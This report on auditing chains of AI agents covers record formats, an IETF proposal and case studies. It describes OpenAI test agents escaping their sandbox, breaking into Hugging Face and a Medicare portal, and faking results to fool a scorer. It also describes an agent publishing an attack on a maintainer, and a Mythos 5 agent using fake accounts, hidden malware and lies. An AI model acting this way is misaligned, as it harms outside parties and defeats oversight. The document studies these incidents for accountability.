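The true chains average 3.2 parties. Alice's name doesn't count for the reservation, because without the planner an investigator cannot tell how her request reached the booking agent.

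Both measures give every action the same weight, so this log's perfect chain for the confirmation email counts as much as its broken chain for the charge, which is the action Alice cares about. Calculating completeness also requires knowing the true chain, as a researcher does when setting up a test. Someone investigating a real dispute doesn't know it, so completeness is better suited to testing a system before a company relies on it.

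Nian and colleagues also prove that if a log has no field for something a rule depends on, nobody can tell from its entries whether anyone broke the rule, no matter how many there are. For example, if the log doesn't record the approved amount, nobody can use it to check whether €640 was over Alice's limit.

Keeping good records inside one system adds little delay. Aegis, a program that two of the paper's authors helped to build, checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes seconds to respond. But its records identify the immediate caller more reliably than the agents before it, and the information about those earlier agents is often held by another company.

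### What each party would record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way for companies to join their records. In its main consumer example, which is close to Alice's, a user asks for a cheap flight, gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket, and cannot tell which of three companies' agents to blame. Under the proposed design, every party would record its own part of the task, and an identifier would travel with the task so that someone could combine the records later.

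In Alice's case it would work roughly like this:

1. Alice asks for a room in Lisbon for at most €400. Her app saves an *interaction record* of the request and gives the task an identifier, "trace-abc".
2. The planner hands on the task and saves a *delegation record*, which lists the giver, the receiver, the permissions and any limits.
3. The planner includes the *audit context* in its request to the booking agent. The context contains the task's identifier, a reference to the previous record, and the names of the agent now acting and the person it acts for. It can travel in a web request's headers or inside the access token.
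4. The booking agent asks the payment service for €640 and passes on the context. Each of them saves a record of the charge. The payment service bases its record on the request it received, whatever the agent says it sent.
5. If Alice approves a higher price along the way, an *authorization transition record* shows her permission before and after.

The payment service's record might look like this:

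```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "del-789",
  "actor": "booking-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "alice",
  "operation": "charge-card",
  "amount": "640 EUR",
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "planner-agent", "booking-agent"]
}
```

The last line gives the chain as a plain list for convenience, while the signed version is in the token's nested "act" claims. An auditor would collect every record marked "trace-abc" and follow each "parent_id" back to the record before it. If Alice's request contained the €400 limit but the planner's delegation record did not, the planner left it out. If both contained the limit, the booking agent did not follow it.

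This works only if the records include the limit and the amount. Kühlewind and Birkholz give sample records with no field for either, but they call the sample fields placeholders and say that delegation records should cover constraints on use.

### Attestation and receipts

The draft adds two optional protections. The first is attestation of the program that produced a record and of that program's configuration. In the weakest form, the agent signs its own record. In a stronger form, a separate verifier checks evidence about the machine, much as SPIRE does before it issues a certificate.

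The second is a *transparency log*, a list that allows additions but no changes or deletions. When a company submits a signed record, the log's operator returns a *receipt* proving that the list contained the record at that time. If the booking company registers its record on Tuesday, it cannot quietly change that record on Friday after Alice complains, or show two auditors different versions. Registration doesn't make a false record true, but the company can no longer deny having made it.

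| Item | Who creates it | Who holds it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction record | The user's side | An audit store | An authorised auditor |
| Delegation record | The agent that hands on the task | An audit store | An authorised auditor |
| Record of an action | The agent and the service, separately | An audit store | An authorised auditor |
| Audit context | Each party passes it on and adds to it | It travels with the request | Every party that receives it, unless encrypted |
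| Attestation | The record's producer or a verifier | Inside the record or linked from it | An authorised auditor |
| Receipt | The transparency log's operator | Inside the record or linked from it | An authorised auditor |

Kühlewind and Birkholz prefer an audit store run by someone other than the agent's operator, because a company's records about itself will not convince an outsider. They also allow a simpler arrangement where each agent keeps its own store and sends copies to the other agent's store. The booking company and the planner's company would then each have a copy of the handover, but an auditor would have to trust the two companies more than if someone else ran the store.

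The draft leaves open who authorises an auditor. Alice has the strongest reason to look at the records, but she might have to persuade three companies to show them to her or someone she chooses.

### The proposal's progress at the IETF

New work at the IETF often starts with a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where engineers discuss whether a problem needs its own working group. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested such a session and aimed to create a group that would define a common record format and a way to pass on the audit context. Kühlewind submitted the request on 22 May, with support from Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined it on 6 July and published no reason with the decision.

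One difficulty was that the proposal overlapped with other groups' work. Thomas Fossati raised this in May in the email thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, and Kühlewind's request listed six groups with overlapping technology, including OAuth and WIMSE. She and Birkholz told the OAuth group by email that the audit work would probably depend on the group's work on delegation.

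Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, raised a more practical problem when he asked for guidance on recording steps in a chain that use cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens instead of OAuth. If the booking agent pays with its company's API key, the payment service receives no token that could carry the audit context. The draft would also allow the context to travel in a header, but the booking agent could then put anything in that header.

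AUDIT got its session in November at IETF 127 in San Francisco. According to the agenda, it lasted 90 minutes, and the chairs ruled out presentations of draft solutions. Kühlewind had ten minutes to present the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Other speakers described needs in consumer services, company cloud systems, and conversations by voice and text. Half an hour of open discussion about the scope and charter followed, then ten minutes for the chairs to question attendees. Chairs usually ask whether people understand the problem, support the charter and are willing to do the work. The answers are advisory, because the IETF's steering group decides whether to create a working group.

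### Why the planner's summary is not enough

A shared format still leaves the question of how much each record should contain. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling agents in regulated industries, requires six items for every action. Suppose the booking agent chose the room and left the payment to a sub-agent:

| Item | In the record of the €640 charge |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and through which agents | Alice, planner, booking agent, payment sub-agent |
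| Which agent chose the action | Booking agent |
| Which agent carried it out | Payment sub-agent |
| Which tool it used | Payment service |
| Under what authority | Charge Alice's card, at most €400 |
| Which rules the software checked, and the results | None |

An agent has only the authority that every party in the chain allows. If the booking company normally lets its agents charge up to €5,000 but Alice allowed the planner only €400, the sub-agent can charge only up to €400. From the last row, an investigator could quickly see that the limit was still in force but nothing checked the charge against it.

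Suppose the sub-agent had sent the booking agent only "Room paid, €640", and the booking agent had sent the planner only "Hotel booked". The planner could log that message accurately and still be unable to establish who made the payment, under what authority, or whether any software had checked the limit, because it never received that information. A language model may also have written the summary, and Ash's claim to have deleted an email shows how wrong such a report can be.

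Besanson therefore requires an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides up work among others, to attach each worker's complete record to its own. The records form a tree, with each worker's actions under the handover that started them. He warns that a summary such as "the agent decided X" hides whether the agent carried out someone's decision or made its own. The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight depends on this difference. Even a complete record can become hard to follow after many handovers, so he also wants it to stay a tree rather than become one long list.

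This is easier inside one company, where the orchestrator can demand full records from its workers. The booking company may refuse to show Alice's planner its internal decisions. Besanson leaves open how to govern a market of agents from companies that don't trust each other. The IETF draft is more practical here because each company could store its own detailed records and share only the identifiers that connect them. An auditor would then need access to every company's records.

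Besanson's evaluation counted rule violations in a simulated purchasing task. The results support putting checks in software, but they are weak evidence that investigators would find the responsible party faster.

### False and missing entries

The companies that produce these records may have reasons to falsify them. Suppose the booking company claims that the planner allowed €700, while the planner recorded €400. Signatures show who made each record, and receipts show when, but neither shows which company is telling the truth. If the planner registered its record before the booking and the booking company registered only after Alice complained, an auditor would have good reason to believe the planner. If both registered at once, the auditor would need other evidence.

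If the booking company deletes its record, the payment service's record may still point to it, so the auditor would know that a record is missing and what to ask for. The booking agent can prevent this by dropping the context and starting a new task identifier, which would make the charge look like an unrelated task. The payment service could refuse requests that don't lead back to a customer, but a dishonest company could invent one.

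Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who collude across all the roles. An unowned agent could also produce flawless records that lead back to a "user" nobody could find.

If the records are missing, the agents' text may still help. Nian and colleagues describe a method that adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's text as the model generates it, so that someone with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for competing methods. If that test also had four to six agents, random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the result would be less impressive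 than the comparison suggests. The method also needs the operators' cooperation in advance, and a payment request may contain too little generated text to carry a pattern.

### When several agents cause the harm together

Even complete and accurate records may not show that a single agent was at fault. Suppose the planner asks a review agent to rate hotels and a price agent to compare them. The review agent overrates an expensive hotel, the price agent leaves out a compulsory fee, and the booking agent combines their answers and books a room for €640. If only one of those mistakes had been made, the total might have stayed under €400.

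The chain behind the charge runs from the payment service through the booking agent and the planner to Alice. The review and price agents are not in that chain because they handed nothing on to the booking agent. The log could score a perfect 1.0 for attribution completeness on this charge while leaving out both mistakes.

For such cases, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network that connects two agents whenever the output of one influenced an action of the other. An investigator would have to reconstruct the relevant part of this network, and would often have to guess the connections because most logs record what each step did but not what it relied on. Besanson's tree would also leave out this influence, since the review agent and the booking agent would be on separate branches under the planner, and their positions would not show that one had influenced the other. Each sample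 record in the IETF draft refers to a single earlier record, so it would need additional references to show several causes.

A full network still wouldn't determine how much each party should pay. It might show that the booking agent read the false rating, but not whether it would have chosen the same hotel anyway. Someone could rerun the agent without the rating, but a language model may choose differently each time, so a single rerun proves little. Dividing the €240 between two or three companies would take many reruns or a rule they had agreed on beforehand.

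### What linked records reveal about Alice

Records detailed enough to identify a faulty agent also contain a lot of information about the person it worked for. Flanagan, who attended the meetings in San Francisco, argues that agents' activities can expose people's aims as well as their actions. A browsing history may show that someone visited several airlines' websites, while an agent's instructions may show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Each company involved may not need all of this information, but linked records could let one of them piece it together.

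Kühlewind and Birkholz note that even the audit context exposes the rough size of a task and who worked on it earlier. They suggest several ways to limit this exposure, but each makes auditing harder.

One remedy is *pairwise identifiers*, a different identifier for each service. The payment service might record Alice's task as 88213 and the hotel as 5190, so they could not match their records by number. Nor could an auditor without a table that links the two. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend this only where nobody needs to connect the records, which rules it out for Alice's dispute unless someone keeps the table. A similar remedy replaces the list of earlier agents with a meaningless code when a task leaves a company. Only that company can translate the code, so it could obstruct an inquiry by losing the translation.

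Encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it suits Alice better. The payment service and the hotel would pass on or store data they couldn't read, and the auditor could still connect their records after a complaint. The auditor could learn more about Alice than either company, so it should have access only after a complaint and only to records of the disputed task.

Companies can also keep Alice's conversation with her planner out of the transparency log and register only a *hash*, a fingerprint of the text that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. When Alice complains, the planner's company produces the conversation and the auditor checks it against the hash. But if the company has deleted the conversation, the auditor can't recover it from the hash. The registration also reveals that something happened at a particular time.

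The draft doesn't mention *selective disclosure*, a related technique that would let a company reveal only parts of a signed record. The signer hashes each field with its own random number and signs the list of hashes. To show an auditor that the limit was €400, the company reveals that field and its random number but keeps the hotel's name and the dates hidden. Without the random numbers, anyone could find a hidden price by hashing every likely amount. The auditor can verify the limit but cannot tell whether a hidden field would change its meaning. If the company conceals a note that Alice later agreed to €700, the auditor could wrongly decide in her favour.

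## The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions: finding out whose agents they were

The audit design proposed to the IETF helps only if agents pass on the task's identifier. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered two outside systems without permission and passed on no such identifier. One system belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and the other was a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took nine days for Hugging Face to learn that the agents were OpenAI's, and twelve weeks for the news to reach the Australian government.

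### Nine days in July

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. It ran many agents at once on a benchmark called ExploitGym, and each was supposed to work alone. The agents escaped their test environment through flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and the first comes from Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

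| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Earliest action by the agents that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11–13 | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's live systems until it cuts them off |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | An alarm at OpenAI reports odd activity on its package server |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
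| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had put OpenAI's data at risk. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the break-in, but at that point OpenAI knew no more than Hugging Face did about who was responsible.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events in the attack, from the malicious dataset that started the intrusion to the later movement through its internal network, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Commercial AI models were hard to use for reading the logs because their safety filters did not distinguish between investigators and attackers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own hardware.

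Hugging Face worked out that the intruder was an AI system, but not which model powered it or who was running it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Most of the evidence pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The agents logged in with access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published, including 14 in a single public dataset. They sent many of their commands through a machine that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had left open an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code there (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents also kept files in a stranger's account at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Hugging Face could have correctly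 traced each of these leads to a careless user.

The only direct trace was the hostname of OpenAI's package server, which turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. It is unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised it before the two companies compared findings. The hostname would have been weak evidence by itself, since an attacker who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace.

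OpenAI's network addresses were probably in the logs as well. OpenAI had invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that on 10 July Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so requests from its addresses would not have looked unusual.

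Hugging Face also could not tell how many agents had attacked it. About 700 had taken part, but its disclosure referred to "an autonomous AI agent", and in Fortune (2026) Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical post-mortem, still describes a single agent cautiously mapping out what it could do.

### The evidence that named OpenAI

The alarm on 19 July was set off by agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, not by the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found the storage account at Organization 1 and saved its files. The next day they noticed Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face then told OpenAI that it had found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server in its own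 investigation.

Neither company could have made this match alone. Hugging Face knew which credentials were missing but had no suspect, and OpenAI did not know what its badly behaved agents had done elsewhere. The match was strong evidence but not quite proof, because files in the storage account were public and someone else could have copied the credentials from there. OpenAI at first concluded only that its agents were probably involved, then confirmed it later from transcripts of what they had done.

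The match came as early as 20 July partly by luck, but it could have come sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI had received. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alarm led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests two days later. Anyone who knew all this on 16 July would have had good reason to check whether Hugging Face's intruder was one of OpenAI's agents, but the incident-response leaders had not understood that the agents were working together.

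### Telling 1,200 agents apart

Once OpenAI knew the agents were its own, investigators still had to work out which of the tens of thousands that had been running had done what. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits on this and related questions. They treated each run on one task as a separate agent, with its own transcript of reasoning and actions.

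The agents had turned the package server into a message board by creating folders whose names were the messages. In the week to 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These covered only about 30% of the messages about the attack. For the next set, OpenAI searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's location, which worked much better and produced 1,196. With both sets combined, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board.

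The names on the board were of limited use. Each agent made up its own, often from the number or title of its task, so agents with the same task had similar names, such as 23619B and 23619E. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project and later realised that it was an agent. The board also did not verify who was writing. Before July, many agents had shared one credential for the package server, which left OpenAI with the same problem that the furniture maker had with its "svc-payables" account.

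The investigators therefore matched messages to transcripts. If an agent's transcript contained the command that created a message's folder, that agent had written the message. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact command for 93 and the probable author of six more. Hugging Face could not have done this even with perfect logs, because only the agents' owner had the transcripts.

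The figure of 700 attackers is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol read all the transcripts and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly prepared to, for example by looking for leaked credentials. The count probably includes agents that never touched Hugging Face's systems and some that joined only briefly. People could check only a small part of its work. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them, although they found no case of this.

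### What the record could not settle

The transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because resetting an agent's virtual machine had erased its recent history. After one such reset, an agent found messages on the board that it had no memory of writing.

At least 96 transcripts also contained a result that an agent had faked. The most advanced method let an agent appear to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer, and all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Wijk and colleagues unless the monitors use a different log from the one the investigators received.

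The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could reverse the apparent order of two discoveries and lead the investigators to credit the wrong agent.

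The agents had trouble identifying each other too. On 13 July one of them admitted on the board that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. Several then began publishing cryptographic keys and signing important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The agents had given themselves stable names, but even all 19 keys would not have helped an outsider trace them to OpenAI.

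Even where the record was accurate, it did not identify a single culprit. Investigators could name the agent behind each step, but each step depended on the others. One agent asked the board for Hugging Face credentials, and a second found some and posted them. The next day, the second agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal files. A third reproduced the method and shared it, after which hundreds more joined in, and a fourth was the first known to run its own commands on the servers.

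Hugging Face did not need this level of detail, because the same company was accountable for all the agents. OpenAI did not need it to stop the agents, because it shut down the whole evaluation. By 23 July, OpenAI had also reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, except for one version that it found and stopped six days later. The individual histories were more useful for understanding how one agent's attack grew to involve hundreds.

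### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June, more than three weeks before they entered Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July | August |
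| OpenAI notifies those affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| From first access to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | 6 to 11 weeks |
| From discovery to notice | Same day | 10 to 40 days |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own findings. In the Medicare case, the dates suggest that the search began with the agents' owner. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was reviewing millions of past agent runs for misbehaviour, and such a review can find access that nobody outside has complained about. Until the review finds it, the affected organisation may not know there is an owner to look for.

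The Medicare delay has two parts that call for different remedies. Better monitoring might have shortened the first, the weeks before OpenAI knew whose agents they were. From that discovery until 10 September, OpenAI knew but had yet to tell the government, though it may have spent some of this time establishing what the agents had done. A signature or register of agents would not have shortened this second part, because OpenAI had already identified the owner. Only a duty to report quickly, or the company's own decision to do so, could have shortened it.

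### What would have shortened the search

| Measure | What it would have told Hugging Face | Could the agents avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Registered network addresses | That some requests came from OpenAI | Yes, by going through someone else's machine |
| Signed requests | That OpenAI's agent had sent the request | Yes, by not signing |
| A contact point at the owner | Whether OpenAI's records matched the intrusion | No, but Hugging Face had to know whom to ask |
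| The owner's own monitoring | Whose agents they were, if OpenAI passed on the warning | Only by disabling or deceiving the monitor |

A public list of the addresses that OpenAI's agents use would have identified the requests of 10 July, but not the later commands from the rented machine, which came from Modal's network. An agent can send commands through another company's network without trying to hide its origin. These agents used the rented machine largely because it gave them more convenient access to the internet.

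Cryptographic signatures on web requests, which some shopping agents already use, would have been better evidence of whose agents these were than an address. But a missing signature means little while most visitors to a website don't sign their requests. If Hugging Face had refused all unsigned requests, it would have shut out the ordinary users whose tokens the agents were using. OpenAI could have made its network gateway add the signature so that the agents couldn't leave it out, but these agents had found a way around the gateway's controls.

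A contact point does not depend on the agent's cooperation. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have sent every large AI developer a list of hashes of the stolen credentials. Each developer could then have searched its own files for a match, and Hugging Face would not have had to reveal the credentials. This would have saved at most four of the nine days, and only if OpenAI had looked in the right place. OpenAI did not find the storage account until after the alarm on 19 July. A contact point would have helped Medicare only if someone in Australia had noticed the access.

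Monitoring by the owner is the only one of the four that could have prevented the attack altogether. OpenAI says that its current system, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI was testing its own system on an incident it already understood, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The monitor also has to run somewhere the agents cannot reach, because these agents took control of several internal systems.

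OpenAI's responders traced the 27 June alarm to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after a severe alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false.

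## The matplotlib dispute: an agent with a stable name and a hidden operator

OpenAI's agents left no name at Hugging Face, but a company owned them and kept their transcripts. By contrast, the coding agent MJ Rathbun had a name, a website and a public work history. In February 2026 it published an attack on a volunteer who had turned down its code. Its operator later issued a statement without giving a real name.

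### A refused contribution

matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The volunteers who run it, called maintainers, decide which changes to accept. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, can propose a change by opening a *pull request*. On 10 February, an account called "crabby-rathbun" opened the request preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. It replaced one function with a faster equivalent, which in one benchmark cut the running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

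Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request because the task was meant for people and the account's website identified it as an agent running on OpenClaw, the software tested in *Agents of Chaos*. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he wrote up the task to give beginners an easy first contribution, even though making the change himself would have been quicker. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have turned down a human's version too.

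The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions. On 11 February it published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, then linked to it from the closed request. Rathbun (2026), in *Two Hours of War*, calls this a "counterattack" and complains that matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh himself.

According to Shambaugh, the attack presented invented details as fact. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its post rather than his. The agent soon published an apology (Willison, 2026), but the attack stayed online.

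### Who ran MJ Rathbun?

For about six days nobody claimed the agent. Shambaugh asked whoever ran it to come forward, anonymously if they liked, and to prove it by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Since an impostor could not post from those accounts, a matching key would have shown that the sender controlled the account without revealing their name.

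The operator then published an unsigned statement on the agent's blog. This was evidence of control, although the agent could post there too. Shambaugh thought a person had written the statement, partly because it contained spelling mistakes and its curly apostrophes suggested a word processor.

The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance.

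| What people learned | On whose word | What remained unverified |
|---|---|---|
| The account belonged to an OpenClaw agent | The agent's website, before the dispute | Which model wrote the attack |
| It was active for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in | GitHub's public record, as Shambaugh compiled it | Whether anyone sent it instructions during that time |
| The operator did not order the attack | The operator, about six days later | All of it, since nobody else has published the messages |
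| The agent's personality file told it "Don't stand down" | The operator and the agent, in largely matching copies | Who wrote that line, and when |
| The operator's name | Nobody who has confirmed it | Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private |

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. The activity record is good evidence against a human pretending, because few people post at regular intervals for 59 hours. It does little to distinguish the other two possibilities, since an operator could order an attack in a few seconds. The matching copies of the personality file are also weak evidence, because the operator controlled both sources.

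The agent's own account was no more reliable. In one comment it said both that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself. The best evidence was probably the message history on its machines. By 21 February the operator was deleting those machines, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

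Even by their own account, the operator set the agent up, told it to answer people without asking, and left it running for six days after the attack. They had all the control an owner has. Whether they also ordered the attack affects how much blame they deserve, but Shambaugh needed to reach them either way.

### What the name was good for

Because the agent used a stable name, MJ Rathbun, maintainers could block its account, Shambaugh could reconstruct its working hours, and other projects could check its past behavior before accepting its code, all without knowing who ran it. But Shambaugh also wanted to know why the attack had happened, which required the personality file and its history. He had to ask strangers online to check whether the agent was theirs.

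Shambaugh had a more orderly experience the same week with Ars Technica, a technology news site. Its article on the dispute contained quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised under his own name. Readers knew whom to blame, and the site wanted to repair its reputation. Shambaugh treats this as an example of accountability working. The comparison is fair, though he did not get everything he asked for there either, and was still pressing the site to explain that its own quotations had been the problem.

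### When a bad reputation costs something

People have long traded and worked under pseudonyms, and they often behave well because a good name is worth keeping. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick worked out when this incentive fails in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, people deal repeatedly with strangers whom they know only by a pseudonym, and anyone can drop a pseudonym and return under another.

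Suppose that cheating gains 10 once. A good name is worth 2 a round, because others cooperate with whoever holds it, and a bad name is worth nothing. Someone with 20 rounds ahead has these choices:

| Choice | Total over 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Stay honest | 20 × 2 = 40 |
| Cheat and keep the bad name | 10 |
| Cheat and take a new name for free | 10 + 40 = 50 |
| Cheat and buy a new name for 15 | 10 − 15 + 40 = 35 |

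If new names are free, cheating beats honesty, and the cheat can do it again next round. At a price of 15, honesty wins by 5. The price does not deter everyone, though. Somebody with *n* rounds left can also cheat and simply do without a good name, which costs 2*n*. Honesty therefore pays only if

$$\min(15,\ 2n) > 10,$$

which means more than five rounds. A member who plans to leave after three loses 6 by cheating and gains 10.

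The example assumes that a new name is worth as much as an old one. A community can change that by distrusting newcomers. If newcomers earn nothing for their first six rounds, anyone who replaces a bad name loses 12, and no one who means to stay gains by cheating. But honest newcomers also lose 12, which is the social cost in the title. Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement does substantially better while names are free.

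MJ Rathbun's name was very easy to replace. The account was ten days old when the dispute began, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), the only source for that date. Because the agent used its own accounts, its disgrace did not damage any name the operator cared about, and the operator could open another account the next day. Bad publicity also works only on someone who minds it. The agent kept submitting code to other projects throughout the dispute, and its published personality file contained no instruction to protect its reputation, so any discipline had to reach the operator.

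A good record can also be a poor guide to future behaviour if the gain from cheating is large enough. In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund found a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression program. An account called "Jia Tan" had added it after about two years of useful work. An attacker may be willing to behave well for that long to gain access to a large share of the world's servers.

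### One party with many names

Before Jia Tan gained control over xz, several other accounts with little history pressed its tired maintainer to accept help. They probably belonged to the same party. The computer scientist John Douceur named this method in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), after a book about a woman with multiple personalities. The attacker pretends to be many people so that others mistake one opinion for a consensus.

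Douceur asked whether members of a network could prevent this without a central authority to verify identities. They could test newcomers directly, for example by making them all solve a hard puzzle at the same time. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member could still pass as ten people, or as any number if the tests took place at different times. Members could instead admit anyone whom three existing members vouch for, but an attacker with three identities inside could use them to vouch for as many more as it liked. Douceur concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions.

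At a fee of 15 per name, ten names would cost 150, which would deter an attacker only if the attack were worth less than that. Labour used to be the larger obstacle, because somebody had to write in ten different voices and remember what each had said, but a language model can do that cheaply.

### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, an agent tried the method on a real maintainer during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was measuring how well agents could hack, and ran the challenge 122 times. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the runs took place from 25 to 28 July, covered seven models, and compared a new practice network with an existing one.

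Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs, based on AlgeriaTech's count of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent mistook two unconnected developers for part of the challenge because of coincidental matches in names and keywords. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes what it did next:

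1. It created GitHub accounts through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, to get round the sign-up checks.
2. From one account, it submitted a pull request that looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malware.
3. From another, it posed as an independent reviewer and recommended the change.
4. It emailed the developers to press them to accept it.
5. When another GitHub user called the code malicious, it denied this, replaced the malware with a new version and claimed to have corrected a mistake.

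The agent also considered starting again under a new identity, as Friedman and Resnick would predict. The maintainer refused the code. The invented reviewer could recommend the change, but only a maintainer could accept it, so extra names gave the agent more influence but no more authority. A project that counted approvals from any account would have been much easier to fool.

By contrast, another Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login in public, where agents in later runs found and used it. An outsider would have seen one account with a continuous history and no sign that several agents had used it.

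The figure of ten runs in 122 can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary coding agent would invent a reviewer. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters meant to block misuse, conditions it called "deliberately permissive", according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The challenge also called for attacking computers, although nobody told the agent to deceive anyone.

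It is also unclear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves the question open. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated repeats of the test. In these repeats, Mythos 5 often concluded that the people were simulated, which was true, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This makes it harder to accept that the agent was honestly confused. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

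### Rules for contributions from agents

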